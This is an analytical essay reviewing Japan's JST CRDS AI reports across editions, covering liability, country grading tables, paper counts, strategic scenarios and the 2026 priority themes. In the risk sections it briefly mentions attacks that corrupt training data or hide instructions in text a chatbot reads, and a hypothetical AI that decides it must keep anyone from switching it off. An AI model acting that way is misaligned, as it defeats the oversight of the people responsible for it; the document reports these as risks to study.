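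JST CRDS suggests that working from concrete cases may suit Japan because the country has few specialists in making international rules, its social values are vague and its people tend to avoid debate. The shortage of specialists is the best of these explanations because specialists can be counted. Japan has also used binding law where it wanted to help developers. Since January 2019, its copyright law has let them pass on training datasets they make from other people's works.

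Liability is a harder problem because ordinary negligence rules make people pay for harm they could have foreseen, and often nobody can foresee what a black-box system will do. CRDS mentions strict liability, which does not depend on fault, as one possible answer. Another is an agreement to defer prosecution if a company helps find the cause of an accident, on the theory that heavy penalties encourage companies to stay silent.

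The American side of the contrast was soon out of date. In the 2026 presentation, CRDS describes the US action plan of July 2025 as a turn from safety towards deregulation and growth. Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, has no penalties, and in practice the government relies on voluntary guidelines for business.

### From principles to risks

In its 2025 companion report on AI research, CRDS described a shift in the debate from ethics and principles to risks and threats. The 2026 edition reflects this shift. It keeps "AI in society", whose topics include principles, law and intellectual property, and gives the technical work its own area, "AI risk countermeasures". That area combines AI software engineering with defences against fakes, hallucination, and attacks on AI systems. An attacker might, for instance, corrupt training data or hide instructions in text that a chatbot reads.

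The change is useful because risks are easier to test than principles. A laboratory can measure how often a model hallucinates, but it could hardly measure whether AI serves human happiness. However, some issues fit the new format badly. Monopoly and autonomous weapons were among the 16 issues of 2024, and neither is in the 2026 chapter's risk table.

That table keeps the five groups of 2024 and adds a few items, such as science that people cannot understand and damage to criminal justice. The last group, which in 2024 was about AI that did not exist yet, has changed the most. JST CRDS now calls it "unexpected behaviour and loss of control" and lists superintelligence and unsuitable subgoals under it. An AI with an unsuitable subgoal might, for example, decide that it can finish its task only if nobody switches it off.

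Alignment is now a keyword in both areas. The risk chapter adds scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise AI whose work is too difficult or too plentiful to check directly. It also covers the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States, Japan and others set up from late 2023. Japan's institute develops methods and standards for evaluating safety. In September 2024 it published a guide to what evaluators should look at, and a year later it released a free evaluation tool.

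Autonomous agents have gained the most prominence. In 2024 JST CRDS discussed them mainly as personal assistants and avatars, and asked who is responsible when an agent departs from its user's wishes and who should control it after the user dies. The 2026 risk chapter has a subsection on the new risks of agentic AI. One of CRDS's ten priority themes is countermeasures to AI risk and a basis for trust, and CRDS gives AI's growing autonomy as the reason for it.

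## Where did they place Japan, and what did they advise?

CRDS compares countries in a table near the end of a chapter. Each country or region gets one grade for basic research and one for applied research and development. An arrow beside each grade shows whether the level is rising, steady or falling. Some of the 2015 tables also include a grade for how well a country turns results into products.

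The wording of the scale changed between editions:

| Grade | Meaning in 2015 | Meaning in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ◎ | Notable activity or results compared with other countries | Particularly notable activity or results |
| ○ | Some activity or results | Notable activity or results |
| △ | No notable activity or results compared with other countries | No notable activity or results |
| × | Nothing worth mentioning | Nothing worth mentioning |

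In 2015 CRDS called the grades absolute, meaning that it did not grade other countries relative to Japan. Two of the four definitions mention other countries, however, so the grades were not strictly absolute. By 2024 CRDS had dropped the word "absolute" and described the grades as its own findings and opinion, which is more accurate.

The new wording also required "notable" activity for a ○, rather than "some" activity, so a country that did the same modest amount of work in both years could fall from ○ to △.

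### Shogi, Go and a puzzling grade

The 2015 table on search and games put Japan behind the United States and Europe:

| Country or region | Basic research | Applied research |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | △ rising | △ rising |
| United States | ○ steady | ◎ steady |
| Europe | ○ steady | ○ steady |
| China | × steady | △ rising |
| South Korea | △ rising | ○ rising |

CRDS thought American basic research had become somewhat less active after computers beat the world chess champion. The United States got its ◎ for using this research in video games. In Europe, the Netherlands was especially strong. China, like Japan in earlier years, was interested in applications and neglected basic research.

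The chapter complains with unusual bitterness that people in Japan long thought it outrageous to use a game as a research problem. American and European researchers meanwhile used chess to develop search methods that later solved many practical problems. They called chess the fruit fly of AI, after the insect that geneticists study. Japan's computing pioneers ignored shogi and Go, two even harder games that were played in Japan. CRDS concluded that Japan had fallen far behind in one of the most basic parts of AI. The situation improved after about 2000, when the Information Processing Society of Japan started a research group on games.

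Japan's △, which means no "notable" results, is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same chapter, where CRDS says shogi research gave Japan a major position in the field. The shogi program Bonanza, written by Kunihito Hoki, learned to judge positions from records of past games, and all the strong programs copied this method. In matches in 2013 and 2014, shogi programs beat professional players by seven games to two, with one draw. The strongest Go program, Zen, was also Japanese. Perhaps the grade reflects the number of researchers, which CRDS considered too small.

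In the machine-learning table a few pages later, CRDS gives Japan a ○ for basic research and lists the success of shogi and Go programs as the first reason. The same achievement therefore supports two different grades in one book. Different specialists probably assigned them, as with the two forecasts about Go, so a one-grade gap between areas may reflect who did the grading more than how the countries performed.

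### From machine learning to AI in society

The next table compares three areas. Each cell lists basic research first, then applied research and, in 2015 only, products. Ontologies are structured descriptions of concepts that let computers connect data by meaning.

| Area and edition | Japan | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, 2015 | ○→ ○→ ○↗ | ◎→ ◎→ ○→ | ○→ △→ △→ | ◎→ ○↗ ○↗ |
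| Ontologies and linked data, 2015 | △→ ○↗ △↗ | ○→ ◎→ ◎↗ | ◎→ ◎↗ ○↗ | △↗ △→ ×→ |
| AI in society, 2024 | ◎→ ○↗ | ◎→ ◎→ | ◎→ ◎→ | △→ △↗ |

Japan had a healthy machine-learning community in 2015 but few papers at the top international conferences. Japanese companies mostly used tools made abroad. The main exceptions were Preferred Infrastructure, which built the machine-learning system Jubatus with the telephone company NTT, and its offshoot Preferred Networks, which had begun working with Toyota on self-driving cars.

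Some of the ideas behind deep learning came from Japan, including Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1979, a layered network for recognising patterns. But by 2015 the field was centred on a few North American universities and Google. CRDS also reported that researchers in the United States could pay people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to label data cheaply, while Japanese researchers had to ask contacts in the US for help because the service was open only to US residents.

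China already had a ◎ for basic research, because only the United States had more papers at machine-learning conferences. Europe did poorly because CRDS thought its researchers still preferred hand-written rules and knowledge bases. However, CRDS put DeepMind in the American row because Google had bought it, so the rows partly reflect who owns a laboratory rather than where its researchers work.

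The closest area in the 2026 edition is "AI models", where JST CRDS describes Japan's foundation models as medium-sized and following others' lead. At the main AI conferences, the United States and China are far ahead, and Japan is in a group with several European countries between third and tenth place.

This doesn't necessarily mean Japan has declined since 2015, when it was one grade below the United States. The 2015 area was about learning methods, whereas the 2026 area also includes language, images and robot movement. Japan may have fallen back, or the wider area may include more subjects it was never good at.

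AI in society is Japan's best result in the table, but JST CRDS uses "basic research" there in an unusual sense, to mean identifying issues and designing institutions. Japan earned its ◎ for policy work, including guidelines from academic societies and ministries, a revised privacy law, and the government's 2019 principles for human-centred AI, which influenced discussions at the G20. Even so, CRDS says in the same chapter that Japan tends to react to rules that Europe has made.

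CRDS gave China a △ even though China published more papers on AI in society in 2021 than any country except the United States. It marked China down for announcing principles but making little visible progress in putting them into practice. That is a reasonable criterion, but it means a country's grade can differ greatly from its research output.

### Papers and patents

For its 2024 analysis, CRDS counted papers and patents in all nine AI areas. Six of them show how much the leaders vary:

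| Area | Countries with the most papers | World's top ten institutions by papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI for perception and motion | China, then the United States | 8 Chinese, no American |
| AI for language and knowledge | United States, then China | 6 American, 3 Chinese |
| Agent technology | United States and China about equal | 4 American, 4 Chinese, 1 French, 1 British |
| Computational brain science | United States (about 30%) | 3 American, 3 German, 2 British, 2 French |
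| AI in society | United States (about 30%), then China (nearly 20%) | 5 American, 2 Chinese, 3 others |
| Cognitive developmental robotics | No country far ahead | 4 Japanese, more than any other country |

In perception and motion, China overtook the United States in share of papers in 2014. In 2019 it also moved ahead in share of the most-cited 10% of papers and on an index meant to measure the strength of patents as well as their number. Eight of the top ten institutions are Chinese, and all eight are academic.

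Yet the best-known machine-learning systems came from the United States, mostly from companies. CRDS took this from Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2023, which shows that universities produced most of the important systems until 2014 and companies led from 2015. Paper counts are a poor guide to a field led by companies, because a company can build an important system without publishing much about it. The paper data also end in 2021, before the generative AI boom, and CRDS warns that American companies pulled further ahead after that.

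CRDS's written summaries mention Japan in only two of the nine areas. In AI software engineering, Japan was ninth by share of papers but fourth by the number of researchers in the world's top 100, behind China, the United States and Britain. The top 100 is ranked by h5-index, which depends on how often other researchers cite someone's recent papers. These figures suggest a fairly small community with several influential members, and they are the analysis's best statistical support for Japan's interest in trustworthy AI.

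The other area is cognitive developmental robotics, which began in Japan. Four of its top ten institutions are Japanese: the University of Tokyo, Osaka University, Waseda and Ritsumeikan. However, the field is small, and no country publishes many papers in it.

In its 2025 analysis, CRDS used the six new AI areas and replaced the written summaries with charts. Japan's lead in developmental robotics probably looks smaller there, even if robotics researchers published as much as before, because the field now shares an area with brain science.

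### Four ways to compete

In 2015 CRDS gave its advice area by area. For machine learning, it wanted free or cheap shared data so that universities and small firms could compete with large companies. For linked data, it wanted ministries to work together on pilot projects, especially in the regions, that could lead to new businesses.

The advice in 2026 is about national strategy. CRDS argues that Japan's economy and its position in world competition call for an investment plan with a convincing story about how the country will compete, and that merely following global research trends is not enough. It offers four scenarios:

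1. *Strong technology.* Japan builds on technologies in which it is already good or is becoming good.
2. *Strong industries.* Japan uses its successful industries as a base for developing competitive technologies.
3. *Early solution of social problems.* Japan meets some problems before other countries do (ageing is the obvious example). If its people accept new technology early, Japanese developers gain experience that they can use abroad.
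4. *Economic security.* Japan keeps and strengthens certain essential technologies because it would be dangerous to depend on others for them.

Some of this reasoning appeared before the 2026 edition. The 2015 chapter on games attributed Japan's progress partly to shogi being a Japanese game, which is similar to the idea of building on local strengths. In the 2024 edition, JST CRDS wrote that making AI safe and reliable also matters for economic security.

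The four scenarios are sensible but very broad. Economic security can justify work on a technology even if Japan is bad at it, and the strong-technology scenario covers the ones Japan is good at. It is hard to think of an important technology that would not fit at least one of the four. A list of the themes CRDS considered and rejected would show how much the scenarios influenced the choice.

### The ten themes of 2026

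The presentation on the 2026 edition shows how many scenarios each priority theme serves, and CRDS links the themes to its strategic proposals from fiscal 2021 onwards.

| Theme | Aim | Scenarios | Strategic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk countermeasures and trust | Reduce AI risks and restore trust in digital society | 3 | Update in preparation |
| Cognitive security | Defend people's thinking and decisions | 2 | Fiscal 2025 |
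| AI transformation | Build common tools for using AI in science and other fields | 2 | Earlier proposal on AI-driven science |
| Next-generation AI models | Find better designs, partly by studying people | 1 | March 2024 |
| Physical AI systems | Make AI that learns and develops in the real world | 2 | Fiscal 2025 |
| Biohybrid robots | Combine living tissue with artificial parts | 2 | None of that name |
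| Causal inference | Find causes in data | 2 | None of that name |
| Optimisation | Find the best actions or designs | 2 | Proposal on decision support |
| Merging communication and computing | Design networks and computation together | 2 | Proposal of the same name |
| AI computing | Run AI quickly with little power | 2 | In preparation |

The theme on risk and trust serves the most scenarios, three, while the theme on next-generation AI models serves only one. The number of scenarios isn't necessarily a measure of a theme's importance, since CRDS could have a very good reason to include a theme that serves only one.

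The table also shows that a proposal can come before its theme. The proposal on next-generation AI models, an update of the fourth-generation proposal, already existed when CRDS made the topic a theme, so CRDS was partly endorsing its own earlier work.

In its draft on AI computing, CRDS expects data centres and small local devices to merge into one pool of computing, with software constantly deciding where each task should run. It therefore proposes work on distributed networks, whole data centres, processors, and the mathematics and physics of computation. It also wants a secure supply chain and low emissions from installation to disposal.

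### What Japan has to build on

CRDS names several Japanese efforts in its 2026 presentation:

- *Language models.* The National Institute of Informatics leads LLM-jp, a project in which universities and companies build open models that are good at Japanese.
- *Robot foundation models.* The AI Robot Association, founded in December 2024, brings companies and universities together to collect data and build open models for robots.
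- *Standards and international rules.* Japan started early on the quality of AI products. It also led the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort in 2023 to agree on rules for generative AI.
- *AI for science.* Japanese researchers were early proponents of the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims at AI that can make major scientific discoveries by itself.
- *Supercomputing.* The Fugaku supercomputer supports 20 research projects in four fields, and work on its successor, Fugaku NEXT, has begun.

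These are mostly signs of effort, and some are too new to count as strengths. In December 2024, LLM-jp released a model with 172 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced four and a half years earlier. That month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one with 671 billion. According to JST CRDS, the economy ministry also pays for computing power through a programme called GENIAC, which chose 10 developers in its first round, 20 in its second and 24 in its third. The later rounds include more small models and models for particular industries.

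There is a good argument for LLM-jp, even though building a smaller copy of someone else's model looks like the trend-following that CRDS advises against. The project publishes its code, training methods and data, so researchers can investigate why such models work, which is much harder with a closed model from OpenAI or Google. Japan also gains people who know how to train large models, and both benefits hold even if few customers ever choose the Japanese model.

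### Does trustworthy AI help a country win?

In the 2021 edition, CRDS presented trustworthy AI as Japan's way to win. The idea is still present in 2026, when CRDS says Japan is holding its own in international standards work, where it promotes safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

The reports offer little evidence that customers reward trustworthiness, which the claim depends on. They show that Japan has guidelines, influential researchers and a voice in standards committees, but not that a Japanese product won a contract because people trusted it more.

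Regulation provides a better argument. JST CRDS points out that the EU's AI Act also applies to Japanese companies that sell in Europe, so an untrustworthy product could lose them a large market. But their competitors have to meet the same rules, so Japanese companies gain an advantage only if they can comply sooner or more cheaply. Work on international standards could help, because companies would have less to change if those standards resembled the guidelines they already follow. CRDS says the Japanese guidelines have contributed to international standards, but it doesn't estimate what this is worth.

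But the recent spread of open models suggests that price and convenience have mattered more to many users than trust. According to JST CRDS, Chinese models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen are spreading because they are easy to obtain and use. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's performance at a much lower cost. CRDS warns that government rules may affect how Chinese services answer questions about politics and history, but the models have spread anyway. The case for trust is stronger for cars or medical equipment, where a mistake can kill someone and the buyer may be liable.

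Outside measures of Japan's position are mixed. The Japanese company NEC has come first several times in face-recognition tests run by the American standards institute NIST. In 2024 Japan had more Competition Grandmasters than any other country on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. CRDS cites both results but admits that Japan's talent pool lacks depth. This fits the paper counts fairly well, in that Japan has excellent people in some specialities but no general lead.

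Neither result supports the claim about trust, because both contests mainly reward accuracy. A better test would see whether customers choosing between equally accurate, similarly priced products prefer the one with better evidence of safety. Trustworthy AI is a reasonable goal for Japan, but the idea that it would help Japan beat competitors is still largely untested.
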